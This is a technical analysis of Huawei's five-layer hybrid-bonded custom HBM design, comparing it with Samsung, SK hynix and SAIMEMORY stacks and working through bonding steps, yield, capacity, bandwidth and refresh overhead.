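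The link is a promising place to save energy. In an HBM2 system that Rambus analysed, the processor's PHY used 33% of the memory power, the DRAM's interface and wiring used 29%, and the DRAM cells and the circuits around them used 37%. The shares will differ in newer memories, but moving data still takes a large part of the power.

The move also frees space on the processor. NVIDIA is developing a custom memory called NVHBM with the controller in the base die. Customers do not have it yet, but NVIDIA expects it to leave up to 25% more area on the processor for computing than standard HBM4E, with up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% lower memory power.

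Samsung estimates a much smaller area for the controller, 5 to 10% of the processor's silicon, and expects 10 to 20% more performance from filling that space with computing cores, according to Tiger Brokers' *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates*, an item in an investor news feed. NVIDIA's figure is probably higher because it includes space saved on the PHY. Samsung's expected performance gain is twice the area, in percentage terms, which is possible if computing cores fill only about half of the processor to begin with. The extra cores would still do little for text generation, which is limited by memory.

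The main drawback is less freedom to change suppliers. A processor designed for standard HBM4 can in principle use stacks from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. A processor with a custom link works only with stacks that have the matching base die, which has to be adapted to each manufacturer's DRAM. NVIDIA wants to avoid this by having several memory makers offer the same NVHBM design, but few companies buy enough memory to get such an arrangement. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, will be the first outside company to work with NVHBM.

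This drawback is small for Huawei because US export rules already keep it from buying from the three big suppliers. The controllers also add heat under the DRAM, but Samsung considers the effect manageable in its own designs.

### What Samsung and SK hynix plan for the base die

Samsung has published the most detailed plan for custom HBM. Sangwook Han of its DRAM design team presented the plan's three stages at Hot Chips in August 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). All three build on HBM4's move to a logic process for the base die.

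Samsung's first stage is the closest to Huawei's design. It replaces the HBM PHY, the largest block on today's base die, with a smaller die-to-die interface and moves the memory controller into the freed space. ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the base die can also hold a small amount of SRAM, the fast memory used in caches, to replace DRAM cells that fail. All the channels could share this SRAM, whereas conventional repair depends on a limited number of spare cells in each DRAM layer.

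In the second stage, Samsung wants to use the remaining space on the base die. It plans sensors for temperature, voltage and ageing, self-test circuits, and connections to additional memory outside the stack. It also wants to add processing elements that do part of the processor's work, so less data has to leave the stack.

The last stage, zHBM, removes the interposer and puts the DRAM directly on top of the processor. In one of Samsung's examples, four such stacks with a 1,200-watt GPU save around 100 watts and provide considerably more bandwidth. zHBM is still some way off, and Samsung (2026) exhibited a concept model in August.

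Samsung also has a paper at ISSCC 2027. 이's *삼성전자, ISSCC 2027서 '500단대 낸드' 메모리 기술 공개* (2026) reports that it presents an all-digital PHY for 3D DRAM that accesses the DRAM layers directly, and describes this as core technology for custom HBM on a 4-nanometre process. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Reportedly Moves Custom HBM Logic Die to 2nm Foundry Process* (2026) reports that Samsung is also designing custom base dies on processes as advanced as 2 nanometres.

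At Hot Chips, SK hynix concentrated on the heat and warping that come with taller stacks, as 이 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, '핫칩스 2026'서 차세대 HBM 병목 다른 해법 제시*. At the trade fair SEMICON Taiwan, it also presented a custom HBM that does some of the computing in the base die. The company claims inference gains of up to 5.15x, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM* (2026). That maximum is probably for a workload that suits the design very well.

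Huawei's memory combines features from different stages of Samsung's plan. It has the controllers of the first stage, but Huawei assembles it by wafer-on-wafer hybrid bonding, which Samsung names as a key technology for zHBM. The title doesn't indicate that the design includes processing elements or additional outside memory, or that Huawei stacks DRAM on a hot processor. That stacking is the difficult part of zHBM, so the bonding alone doesn't put Huawei two stages ahead. The title does suggest that Huawei has adopted a demanding way of joining layers sooner than Samsung's plan for custom HBM requires.

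### Where the 4,096 data pins might be

DQ normally means a pin on the connection between a memory controller and its DRAM. In standard HBM, that connection crosses the interposer, so the DQs are also the pins through which data leave the stack.

Because the memory controllers are inside the stack, Huawei's 4,096 DQs might run only from the controllers up to the DRAM layers, through hybrid-bonded contacts. The link to the processor could then have almost any width. For example, 1,024 data lines at 16 Gb/s would carry as much as 4,096 DQs at 4 Gb/s.

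If so, the usual comparison with HBM4's interface width, which 王 also makes, is misleading, because HBM4's 2,048 pins lead out of the stack and Huawei's 4,096 may not. It would then be better to compare Huawei's figure with the number of connections between the base die and the DRAM layers of an HBM4 stack. There could be more than 2,048 of those, given that Samsung quadrupled its through-silicon vias when it doubled its pins, although some vias carry power or commands. Huawei's memory might therefore be no wider on the inside than its rivals.

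A stack with different inner and outer widths would have precedent. SPHBM4, JEDEC's low-pin version of HBM4, uses the same DRAM stacks. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that it combines the traffic of four data signals on each external line. Samsung's all-digital PHY could be another example, if "direct access" to the DRAM layers means that the PHY is inside the stack.

There are good arguments for the other reading, in which the 4,096 pins lead to the processor. The title attaches the number to the memory as a whole ("4096-DQ Custom HBM"), and engineers used to 1,024 and 2,048 DQs would take it as the next number in that series. The contacts would also fit. Woo and colleagues give a minimum spacing of 65 micrometres for the microbumps under an HBM4 stack, and at that spacing 4,096 microbumps cover about 17 square millimetres, not counting power and ground. Huawei could have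 kept a wide link and moved the controllers into the stack for other reasons, such as freeing space on the processor.

If Huawei's 4,096 DQs never leave the hybrid-bonded stack, it is also a little odd that there are only twice as many as in HBM4. Samsung expects wafer-on-wafer bonding to allow more than ten times as many vias per area as stacking individual chips. But ten times the connections could mean ten times the data and far more power, as Samsung warns, and the link to the processor would have to keep up. Huawei may also have wanted to keep HBM4's 64-bit channels to avoid redesigning the DRAM from scratch.

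The internal reading seems somewhat more likely. Much of the benefit of moving the controllers into the stack comes from removing the wide external interface. A design that kept 4,096 lines to the processor would lose much of that benefit and still have the controllers' heat in the stack. This is an inference from how other companies build custom HBM, and a block diagram in the paper could prove it wrong. If it is correct, the processor's bandwidth depends on the width and speed of a link that the title does not mention.

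## Joining five wafers by hybrid bonding

In hybrid bonding, the surface of each wafer is a flat sheet of insulator, usually silicon oxide, with copper pads set into it. When two surfaces meet, the insulator sticks at once, and heat later joins each copper pad to the one opposite. "Hybrid" refers to these two kinds of bond. A stack of five wafers has four joints, so whoever made Huawei's memory had to carry out most of the process below four times.

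### From polished wafer to finished stack

To make the copper pads, the manufacturer etches small pits into the oxide, fills them with copper and polishes the surface until metal remains only in the pits. The polishing deliberately leaves the copper 2 to 4 nanometres below the oxide, and this depth has to be right to within a nanometre across a wafer 300 millimetres wide. Tobias Wernicke and Bernd Dielacher of EV Group, an Austrian maker of bonding machines, explain the process in the trade magazine Chip Scale Review (2026).

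The recess gives the copper room to expand. Copper grows by about 17 millionths of its length per degree, so a pad one micrometre deep gains almost 5 nanometres between 20 and 300°C, while the oxide hardly changes. Two facing pads that each start 3 nanometres down will meet and press together. If the polishing removes too much copper, a fault known as dishing, the pads never touch, and if it removes too little, they meet first and hold the oxide apart. The oxide also has to be smooth to within an atom or so, with a permissible variation of around 0.2 nanometres according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026).

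A plasma, or electrically charged gas, then activates the surfaces by adding hydroxyl groups, each made of one oxygen and one hydrogen atom. These later react with the hydroxyl groups on the opposite wafer to form permanent bonds. Without this step, bonding would require a temperature above the roughly 400°C that finished circuits can withstand. The manufacturer also has to keep the copper from oxidising before the wafers meet.

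Next, the bonding machine lines up marks on the two wafers. Solder joints tolerate modest errors because the metal melts and gives way, but hybrid bonds stay where they first touch. The machine can correct a shift or a rotation fairly easily, but a difference in size is more troublesome. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths per degree, so if one wafer is a tenth of a degree warmer than the other, its edge lies 39 nanometres too far out. That is about as much as the total misalignment in the best result so far. The Belgian research institute imec and EV Group kept the misalignment below 40 nanometres on every die of a 300-millimetre wafer, with pads only 200 nanometres apart, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec and EV Group demonstrate wafer to wafer hybrid bonding*. Huawei has not disclosed its spacing, but pads a few micrometres wide would tolerate errors of hundreds of nanometres.

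The wafers touch at room temperature. A pin presses the centre of the upper wafer down while a vacuum holds its edge, and the contact spreads outward in a wave. The pin stretches the upper wafer slightly, and machines compensate by curving the lower one to match. The wave also travels around the copper pads, which makes it almost square instead of round and distorts the wafer in ways that are harder to correct. A single dust particle less than a micrometre across can hold the surfaces apart over many pads.

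Heating, or annealing, makes both bonds permanent. The hydroxyl groups react to form strong chemical bonds, and copper atoms diffuse from each pad into the one opposite. The copper stays solid, so the wafers don't slide. About 300°C is common, but Wernicke and Dielacher warn that combinations of logic and memory may have to stay below 200°C to avoid mechanical stress and the diffusion of atoms to places where they do harm. At 200°C, the one-micrometre pad from the example above grows by only 3 nanometres, barely enough to reach the pad opposite. EV Group suggests using copper with finer grains, because atoms move faster along the boundaries between grains. In a five-wafer stack, the first two wafers are normally heated again for each of the three later joints.

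The manufacturer then grinds down the back of the upper wafer while the lower one supports it. A wafer starts at 775 micrometres thick, and the layers in today's tallest HBM are around 50. Grinding can crack or warp the silicon, or leave it uneven. For extremely thin layers, EV Group sells a process that fixes the wafer to a temporary silicon carrier and releases it afterwards with an infrared laser.

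The thinned back has no contacts yet, so the manufacturer etches holes through the silicon to the wiring below, lines them with insulator and fills them with copper to make the TSVs. Some manufacturers make the vias before bonding, and grinding then exposes their ends. SK hynix's main concerns with vias are uneven processing, yield and copper contamination, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Once the vias are in place, the manufacturer covers the back with fresh oxide and copper pads, polishes it, and bonds the next wafer. The fourth joint needs as flat a surface as the first, but by then the stack contains three thinned wafers that may have warped it.

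Finally, a saw or laser cuts the bonded wafers into separate stacks. Cutting can chip the edges or start cracks between layers, but because it comes last, debris can't land on a surface that still has to bond.

### How many connections fit

HBM makers now join chips with microbumps in one of two ways. In thermo-compression bonding, a machine heats each chip and presses it onto the stack, and a film fills the gaps. In mass reflow with molded underfill (MR-MUF), which SK hynix uses, a machine stacks all the chips, an oven melts the bumps together, and a molding compound then fills the gaps. MR-MUF works better with thin, warped chips, but its filling conducts heat less well.

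Melted bumps need some distance between them, or neighbours would touch. SK hynix says MR-MUF can't go below a spacing, or pitch, of 18 micrometres. Tom's Hardware gives 10 micrometres for HBM4, which is hard to square with this, and SK hynix is the better authority on its own process. On a square grid, the number of connections per square millimetre is

connections per mm² = 1,000,000 ÷ pitch², with the pitch in micrometres.

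| Pitch | Connections per mm² | Area for 4,096 connections |
|---|---|---|
| 40 µm (older microbumps) | 625 | 6.6 mm² |
| 18 µm (limit of MR-MUF) | 3,100 | 1.3 mm² |
| 6 µm (TSMC's hybrid bonding now) | 27,800 | 0.15 mm² |
| 3 µm (planned by Intel) | 111,000 | 0.04 mm² |

Connection density is proportional to the inverse square of the pitch, so reducing the pitch from 18 to 6 micrometres gives nine times as many connections in the same area. Imec and EV Group's 200-nanometre pitch would give 25 million connections per square millimetre.

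Huawei did not need hybrid bonding to get 4,096 pins. As the last column shows, 4,096 data connections would fit into 1.3 square millimetres, about 1% of the area of an HBM4 chip, even with the tightest MR-MUF bump spacing. Power, ground and command lines would need several times that area, but this would still be a small part of the chip. An HBM4 stack from SK hynix already has 16,148 microbumps under its base die and over 20,000 TSVs, on a footprint of 12.8 by 11 millimetres. KAIST's HBM5 forecast also suggests that 4,096 pins are possible without hybrid bonding.

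In a five-layer stack, TSVs are likely to limit the number of connections before the bonding pads do. A signal travelling from the bottom layer to the top can cross the silicon of the layers between only through TSVs. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC gives a density of about 14,000 signals per square millimetre for two logic chips bonded face to face, but about 1,500 where the signals pass through TSVs.

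Microbumps also have practical advantages. Calvin Lee of the Taiwanese packaging company ASE argues in Chip Scale Review that they use equipment and materials many suppliers already have, while hybrid bonding needs the cleanliness of a chip factory and recipes that are hard to move from one plant to another. ASE makes money partly from microbumps and EV Group partly from hybrid bonders, but the two companies largely agree that hybrid bonding packs connections far more tightly and leaves far less room for error.

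### Thickness, signal path and energy

Without bumps and filler, the gap between layers almost disappears. This matters most in tall stacks. If 20 DRAM layers have to fit into 775 micrometres, ignoring the base die, each can be almost 39 micrometres thick with no gaps. A gap of, say, 10 micrometres per layer would reduce that to less than 29 micrometres. Thicker silicon is easier to handle and spreads heat better, so SK hynix promotes hybrid bonding mainly for stacks of 20 layers or more.

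Five layers don't have this problem, because at 50 micrometres each they total 250 micrometres, less than a third of the permitted height. Huawei could leave one outer wafer more than 500 micrometres thick and still match the height of an HBM4 stack. So Huawei probably didn't choose hybrid bonding to save height, unless the memory has to fit in a much tighter space than the usual one beside a processor.

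Hybrid bonding also shortens the signal path, but only inside the stack, where the vertical path through five layers is a fraction of a millimetre with either kind of joint. If the data then cross an interposer to the processor, they travel several more millimetres, and hybrid bonding between the memory layers does not shorten that distance.

The energy saving comes mainly from lower capacitance. A bump and its pads are large pieces of metal, while a hybrid bond can be a few micrometres wide and has almost no height. A via through 3 micrometres of silicon also has much less resistance and capacitance than an equally wide one through 50. This lets a designer run the lines at a lower voltage or drive them with smaller transistors. If Huawei's 4,096 data pins connect only the controllers and the DRAM, which is somewhat more likely (see the previous section), nearly the whole length of each connection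 has these lower values. Otherwise, the interposer wiring would still account for most of the capacitance.

### Whole wafers or single chips

The alternative to Huawei's wafer-on-wafer bonding is die-to-wafer bonding, in which the manufacturer cuts one wafer first, tests its chips and places the good ones individually.

Joining whole wafers is faster than placing individual chips on a wafer, and it allows a finer pitch. The best die-to-wafer result at ECTC 2026, a packaging conference, had a pitch of 1 micrometre, five times the wafer-to-wafer record. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 450 chips with the footprint of an HBM4 stack. The Dutch equipment maker Besi rates its bonders at close to 2,000 chips an hour, so one machine would need about 13 minutes to place one layer and almost an hour to place the four layers on top of the first. A wafer bonder aligns all 450 chips at once.

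A wafer-on-wafer process can't leave out bad chips, so one defective chip in any layer spoils the stack, and the losses compound with each added wafer. All layers, including the logic layer, must also be the same size, but this is a mild restriction for HBM, where they are already similar in size.

Five layers are a sensible compromise. Wafer-on-wafer bonding of a 12-high HBM4 stack and its base die would combine the defects of 13 wafers and repeat the thinning and heating a dozen times. With five wafers, the losses from defects and the accumulated stress are much smaller. Huawei may have stopped at five for that reason, although it could also have chosen a low stack because it wanted bandwidth more than capacity.

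Some memory makers already bond several whole wafers with copper. At the 2026 VLSI Symposium, a chip conference in Honolulu, the Japanese flash memory maker Kioxia and its American partner Sandisk presented a design that joins two wafers of flash cells and a wafer of control circuits. According to the symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026), the design stored four bits per cell reliably. However, flash is a different technology from DRAM, and the design joins three wafers rather than five.

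### The nine-layer stack from SAIMEMORY, Intel and PSMC

The published design most similar to Huawei's comes from the same symposium. SAIMEMORY, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, developed it with Intel, the Taiwanese chip foundry PSMC and the memory designer AP Memory. The VLSI Symposium's *2026 Technical Program* (2026) describes it as a stack of nine wafers with only about 3 micrometres of silicon in each memory layer.

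This stack uses fusion bonding, which joins only the oxide surfaces of the wafers. Unlike hybrid bonding, it uses no copper pads at the joint, so it doesn't connect the wafers electrically. SAIMEMORY and its partners make the connections afterwards by cutting holes through the whole stack and filling them with metal. They call the result "via-in-one" because one continuous via serves all the layers, whereas a hybrid-bonded stack has a separate via in each layer and copper joints between the layers.

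Each layer has about 13,700 vias, spaced at a pitch of 20 micrometres, which run through oxide slots measuring 10 by 85 micrometres. On its way down, each via touches metal rings in each layer's wiring. The team chose closed, O-shaped rings because they had 40% less contact resistance than C-shaped ones. Resistance varied by less than 10% from via to via, the memory worked at 0.95 to 1.2 volts, and the stack passed reliability tests.

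With fusion bonding, the manufacturer doesn't have to control the depth of copper pads to a nanometre and fills the vias once instead of eight times. The abstract accordingly presents the architecture as cost-effective. However, the silicon has to be extremely thin, because a single etch must go through every layer. Each via is also in the same place in every layer and connects them all to one shared line. Hybrid bonding lets a designer end a connection at any layer and use the space above it for something else, which is useful if each layer has its own channels.

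The team reports a bandwidth of about 0.25 terabits per second per square millimetre and an energy use of less than 0.7 picojoules per bit for moving data. It also gives a limit of 0.35 watts per square millimetre for data transfer. Multiplying the first two figures gives at most about 0.175 watts per square millimetre, half the limit, so the limit either has a generous margin or covers something the energy figure leaves out.

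The hardware site TechPowerUp applied the bandwidth figure to a 10-gigabyte module of 171 square millimetres and estimated a total of 5.3 TB/s, which TrendForce's *PSMC Joins Intel, SAIMEMORY to Demo 9-Layer Via-in-One Architecture* (2026) repeats. At 0.7 picojoules per bit, moving that much data would take about 30 watts. If the 13,700 vias serve a chip of this size, each would carry 3.1 Gb/s on average. Some vias must supply power, so those carrying data would run somewhat faster. That is still slow by HBM4 standards, and it shows that a stack of bonded wafers can reach a high bandwidth by using many slow connections.

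SAIMEMORY's 5.3 TB/s is more than double what a typical HBM4 stack delivers, according to TrendForce, but the advantage over newer memory is smaller. If SK hynix's HBM4E has the same footprint as its HBM4, its 4.1 TB/s amounts to 0.23 terabits per second per square millimetre, nearly as much as SAIMEMORY's stack. SK hynix also fits 48 gigabytes into that footprint. The energy figure is the stronger argument for SAIMEMORY's approach, but it covers only data movement, so it isn't comparable with figures for a whole memory, which include reading the cells.

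SAIMEMORY's paper may also help explain Huawei's title. The symposium's summary describes the paper's nine layers as one of logic and eight of DRAM. By the same count, Huawei's five layers would be one of logic and four of DRAM. But SAIMEMORY's abstract also uses the phrase "9-stacked DRAM", so the wording is inconsistent even within one project.

The partners behind SAIMEMORY's memory aim to finish a prototype by 2027 and start mass production in 2029. TrendForce reports that SoftBank plans to invest roughly 3 billion yen up to the prototype stage. Huawei has published no schedule for its design. If its schedule is similar, a working chip shown at a conference in early 2027 could lead to products around the end of the decade, though Huawei may be faster or slower.

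### Why Samsung and SK hynix have put it off

Samsung and SK hynix have worked on hybrid bonding for years, but neither sells HBM made with it. Samsung publicly committed in May 2025 to using it for HBM4, but then stayed with thermo-compression bonding. The main reason for the delay is a change to the permitted stack height.

Up to HBM3E, a stack could be 720 micrometres tall. For HBM4, JEDEC raised the limit to 775. The extra 55 micrometres are enough for 16 DRAM layers with microbumps, though only just. SK hynix thins its chips to around 50 micrometres and halves the gaps compared with a 12-layer stack, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026). (Sixteen layers of exactly 50 micrometres would already be too tall, so the average must be a little lower.)

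The limit is 775 micrometres because that is the thickness of a standard logic wafer. Manufacturers grind the processor and the memory stacks beside it to the same height so that a cold plate can rest on both. A taller stack would stand higher than the processor, as Jaesik Lee, a vice president at SK hynix America, explained at Hot Chips in August 2026. The industry is nevertheless discussing a further increase for stacks of 20 layers. Tom's Hardware gives a range of 825 to 900 micrometres, while TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) reports discussion of 900 to 1,000. Either increase would again postpone the need for hybrid bonding, but someone would first have to deal with the uneven surface under the cold plate.

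Demand for very tall stacks has also been weaker than expected. A memory executive cited by TrendForce said that talks with customers about 16-layer HBM remain limited and that 12 layers will stay the mainstream for HBM4E. Both Korean companies are testing other ways to remove heat, which weakens another argument for hybrid bonding.

Cost is the other obstacle. Digital Today reports that it has led the three big memory makers to consider introducing hybrid bonding gradually, alongside improved MR-MUF. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and problems with process control now threaten even its introduction with HBM5. The heat and dishing in that headline both arise in the process described above, where chemical-mechanical polishing (CMP) can remove too much copper.

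SK hynix's timetable is the clearer of the two. Lee said the company does not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E, so HBM5 is the earliest possibility. In April, the market researcher Counterpoint forecast that SK hynix would launch HBM5 in 2029 and adopt hybrid bonding before its rivals, according to The Financial News' *SK hynix to adopt hybrid bonding early, launch HBM5 in three years* (2026). The forecast may be too optimistic about that lead. Hart (2026), in *SK Hynix HBM Faces Bonding Setback Amid Micron Strike*, reports that SK hynix had no hybrid-bonded samples in production in October because of development problems, and that Samsung had reportedly shipped samples first. Nobody has confirmed which generation Samsung's samples belong to, how many layers they have or who received them.

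TechNews' *三星混合鍵合 HBM 延至 2029 年，瞄準輝達 Feynman 平台一次亮相* (2026) relays Korean industry talk that Samsung may delay large-scale production of hybrid-bonded HBM to 2029 or 2030, in time for Nvidia's Feynman processors. If so, and if HBM5 enters production around 2028, Samsung's first HBM5 stacks would still have microbumps. Samsung is also preparing a production line with about 50 hybrid bonders at Pyeongtaek, according to Wang's *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (2026). The two reports are compatible, since Samsung would have to install and tune its machines well before mass production in 2029, and the line will also make logic chips.

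Huawei is working on a different problem from Samsung and SK hynix, so its result doesn't show that it has overtaken them. Samsung's planned line places single chips on wafers, and SK hynix's process also places chips individually, because both companies want stacks of 16 or 20 layers and need to keep bad chips out of them. Their processes must also work cheaply on millions of stacks. Huawei has joined five whole wafers, which is easier in several respects, and it only needs enough working samples to measure for a conference paper.

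The Korean companies' reasons for waiting also apply only partly to Huawei. A five-layer stack was never close to the height limit, so relaxing the limit makes no difference. High costs matter less to Huawei because it can't buy HBM from the three main suppliers. But its manufacturing partner would have to overcome the same difficulties with polishing and heat, with less experience of HBM than Samsung or SK hynix.

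## Yield, capacity and heat in a five-layer stack

Because wafer-on-wafer bonding can't leave out bad chips, a five-layer stack works only if the chips in the same position on all five wafers are good and all four joints between them hold. The share of working stacks is therefore

stack yield = layer yield⁵ × bond yield⁴

Suppose the layer yield, the share of good chips on each wafer, is 90%, and the bond yield, the share of chips for which a joint succeeds, is 98%. A stack needs five good layers and four good joints, so about 54% of stacks work (0.9⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.54). If the layer yield is 95%, about 71% work. These yields are illustrative, because Huawei has not published any.

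| Good chips per wafer | Success per joint | Working stacks, 5 layers | Working stacks, 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 98% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 98% | 71% | 40% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 78% |

The last column is for a 12-layer HBM stack and its base die, if a manufacturer bonded them as whole wafers too.

Lin, Chiang and colleagues (2015), in *Redundancy architectures for channel-based 3D DRAM yield improvement*, multiply the yields of the chips in the same way and warn that stacks become too expensive unless both the memory and logic chips have high yields. Real stacks may do slightly better than the formula, because bad chips often cluster near the edge of a wafer and so tend to end up in the same stacks. Companies rarely publish figures that could test this. *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) mentions a three-layer prototype from 2009 with a yield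 of up to 60%, and better results since. At the same loss per layer, five layers would yield about 43%.

### Testing chips before stacking

Makers of ordinary HBM avoid most of this loss by testing the chips while they are still on the wafer and stacking only the good ones. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix also tests each finished stack before mounting it, so that a defective stack doesn't waste expensive interposer space.

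With 90% good chips and 98% success per joint, a manufacturer that tests chips before bonding them uses about 6.0 chips for every working five-layer stack, while one that bonds whole wafers uses 9.2. The gap is larger for a new manufacturing process. According to Ahmad and colleagues, only about 50% of the chips from Samsung's newest DRAM process were good in 2025. Samsung could still make HBM4 from them, at a higher cost. If it had bonded the same wafers whole, almost all the resulting stacks would have been scrap.

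Testing is still useful when the wafers stay whole. A manufacturer can set aside the worst wafers and combine those whose bad chips are in similar positions. If the bad chips in all five wafers lined up perfectly, the stack yield in the 90% example would rise from 54% to 83%. Matching real wafers raises yield much less, because defects are partly random and the manufacturer has a limited number of wafers to choose from.

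### Particles and spare connections

The 98% bond yield in the example is demanding. *YAP+* (Chen and Gupta, 2025) models how misalignment, badly recessed copper and particles cause hybrid bonds to fail. A particle one micrometre thick can leave a gap hundreds of micrometres wide. In wafer-to-wafer bonding, the contact wave that spreads from the centre also leaves a trail of smaller gaps, often several millimetres long, behind the particle. These trails rarely form when a machine places single chips, so wafer-to-wafer bonding is more sensitive to particles.

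Chen and Gupta use a baseline of 0.1 particles per square centimetre, or about 70 on a 300-millimetre wafer. If each particle spoils one stack with the footprint of HBM4, about 87% of stacks survive one joint and 57% survive four, before counting defects in the chips themselves. Reaching 98% per joint would require no more than about ten harmful particles per wafer. In the model, cutting particles tenfold gives a particle-limited yield of about 99% per joint for chips of up to 100 square millimetres. An HBM4 chip is larger, at about 141 square millimetres.

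Individual connections can also fail. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for multi-chip systems, calculates the yield of a joint by raising the yield of one connection to the power of the number of connections. If one connection in 10,000 fails at random, only 66% of joints with 4,096 data connections carry every signal. Giving each connection a spare raises that to more than 99.99%, because a signal is lost only if both fail.

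Spares are less effective against particles, which often destroy a connection and its neighbours together. Chen and Gupta found that spares in wafer-to-wafer bonding helped substantially only when they were more than about 400 micrometres from the originals. For single chips, 200 micrometres was generally enough. Sharing one spare among 20 connections didn't help against particles. Hybrid bonding pads are so small that Huawei would have room for a spare for every data connection, but the extra wiring needed to reach distant spares could slow signals down.

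The position of the connections also affects yield. Chen and Gupta found that, with pads 0.3 micrometres apart, clustering the essential connections in the centre of the chip gave a particle yield more than 3% higher than putting them around the edge. HBM already has a central band of through-silicon vias, so Huawei could keep that layout. However, spreading 64 channels across the chip to shorten their wiring would lose some of the yield advantage.

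### Repairing cells and giving up layers

DRAM makers already put spare rows and columns of cells on every chip. They test each chip and program it to use spares in place of faulty cells, so a chip with a few bad cells still counts as good. In the example, if repairs raise the layer yield from 90% to 95%, the stack yield rises from 54% to 71%.

Some repairs should wait until after bonding, because the repeated heating can weaken cells that passed an earlier test. Huawei's memory controllers could help with these repairs if they share a logic layer with a test engine and a table of faulty addresses. Error correction adds further protection. Since HBM3, each 256-bit access has included 16 extra bits for the system's use, in addition to a separate correction code inside the DRAM, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). But if a manufacturer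 uses error correction to hide permanent faults, less of it is left for errors that appear later.

Layers can also share spare memory blocks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Review of Bumpless Build Cube* describes wafer-on-wafer DRAM in which a good block in one layer can replace a faulty one above or below it, so a faulty block doesn't have to ruin the stack. This requires extra vertical connections and leaves less storage for users.

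More drastically, Huawei could switch off a whole layer. If four of the five layers are DRAM and the stack can work with three, the yield in the 90% example rises from 54% to 79%. Such a stack would lose a quarter of its capacity and, if each layer has its own channels, a quarter of its bandwidth. The dead layer would still have to pass power and signals to its neighbours. Processor makers routinely sell chips with some faulty cores switched off, so the idea isn't far-fetched, but the paper's title doesn't indicate that Huawei does this.

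### How much the stack could hold

Samsung's 36-gigabyte HBM4 has twelve DRAM layers, so each holds 3 gigabytes. If Huawei's stack has four such layers and one logic layer, it holds 12 gigabytes, a third as much as Samsung's. Three DRAM layers would hold 9 gigabytes and five would hold 15.

The best guess seems to be that four of the five layers are DRAM. In *Tasa*, a Peking University study, He, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulate a hybrid-bonded stack with four DRAM layers on one logic layer. They explain that they chose four with manufacturing capability in mind. This suggests that Chinese chip designers consider the arrangement practical, though it is not evidence about Huawei's chip in particular.

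The capacity of each layer is harder to guess. If Samsung's 48-gigabyte HBM4E has twelve layers, each holds 4 gigabytes, and four would hold 16. Each DRAM layer in SAIMEMORY's nine-wafer stack holds 1.125 gigabytes, according to figures released by the VLSI Symposium (2026), so four would hold only 4.5. An older DRAM process, more banks or more vias would all bring Huawei's capacity closer to the lower figure.

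Larger layers would hold more data. He and colleagues use DRAM layers of 20 by 24 millimetres that hold 12 gigabytes each, for 48 gigabytes in all. But larger layers are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects are random, doubling the area of every layer squares the stack yield, which would fall from 54% to 30% in the 90% example. Two small stacks side by side would therefore waste far less silicon than one large stack of the same capacity. Micron estimates that HBM3E already takes about three times as much silicon as DDR5 for the same capacity.

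A third way to add capacity is to build the stack from several bonded groups. A manufacturer could bond four DRAM wafers, cut them into four-layer groups, test these and put three good ones on a base die to get twelve DRAM layers and 36 gigabytes. In the 90% example, about 62% of the groups would pass, while 20% of stacks would work if the manufacturer bonded all 13 wafers at once. "5-Layer" could refer to one group in a taller stack, but the simpler reading is that the whole stack has five layers.

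### Bandwidth at the expense of capacity

A designer might accept a low-capacity stack because text generation often needs bandwidth more than capacity. A language model with 100 gigabytes of weights fits in either three 36-gigabyte stacks or nine 12-gigabyte stacks, since both sets total 108 gigabytes. If each stack delivers the HBM4 standard's 2.05 terabytes per second, reading all the weights once takes about 16 milliseconds with the three large stacks and between 5 and 6 milliseconds with the nine small ones. A single user could therefore get tokens up to three times as fast with the small stacks.

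The nine stacks would take up far more space in the package, though, and might have to be split between two processors. Huawei would need twelve to match the 144 gigabytes that 王 reports for a memory it has announced for its Ascend processors. Small stacks are also poorly suited to serving many long conversations at once, because the conversations can fill more memory than the model's weights do.

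Some designers pair fast memory with larger, slower memory. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) notes that the base die of a custom HBM can connect to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. It adds that AMD's coming MI450 processor will support LPDDR for extra capacity. Huawei could keep constantly used data in the five-layer stack and the rest in slower memory.

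A low stack also has fewer banks, which limits its bandwidth for scattered reads. Each HBM4 layer from Micron has 256 banks, so a 12-layer stack has 3,072. By the estimate in the section on channels, that is just about enough to reach the standard's full bandwidth with scattered 32-byte reads. Four such layers have only 1,024 banks and would reach about 0.7 terabytes per second with the same reads, however many data pins they have. Huawei could divide its layers into more banks, but each bank needs its own control circuits, which take area from the cells. Programs that read long runs of data in order would be slowed much less.

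### Why hot DRAM slows down

DRAM capacitors leak mostly through the transistors that connect them to the rest of the chip. At higher temperatures, more electrons have enough energy to get through, so the controller must refresh the cells more often. He et al. assume that the time allowed between refreshes halves for every 10°C above 85°C.

Long, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Upright DRAM on Logic* that refreshes make a channel unavailable 9% of the time below 85°C, because each refresh blocks all the channel's banks for 350 nanoseconds and the controller sends one every 3.9 microseconds. Above 85°C, refreshes come twice as often. The last column of the table extends their calculation to the higher temperatures that He and colleagues consider.

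| Temperature | Time to refresh every row | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|
| up to 85°C | 32 ms | 9% |
| up to 95°C | 16 ms | 18% |
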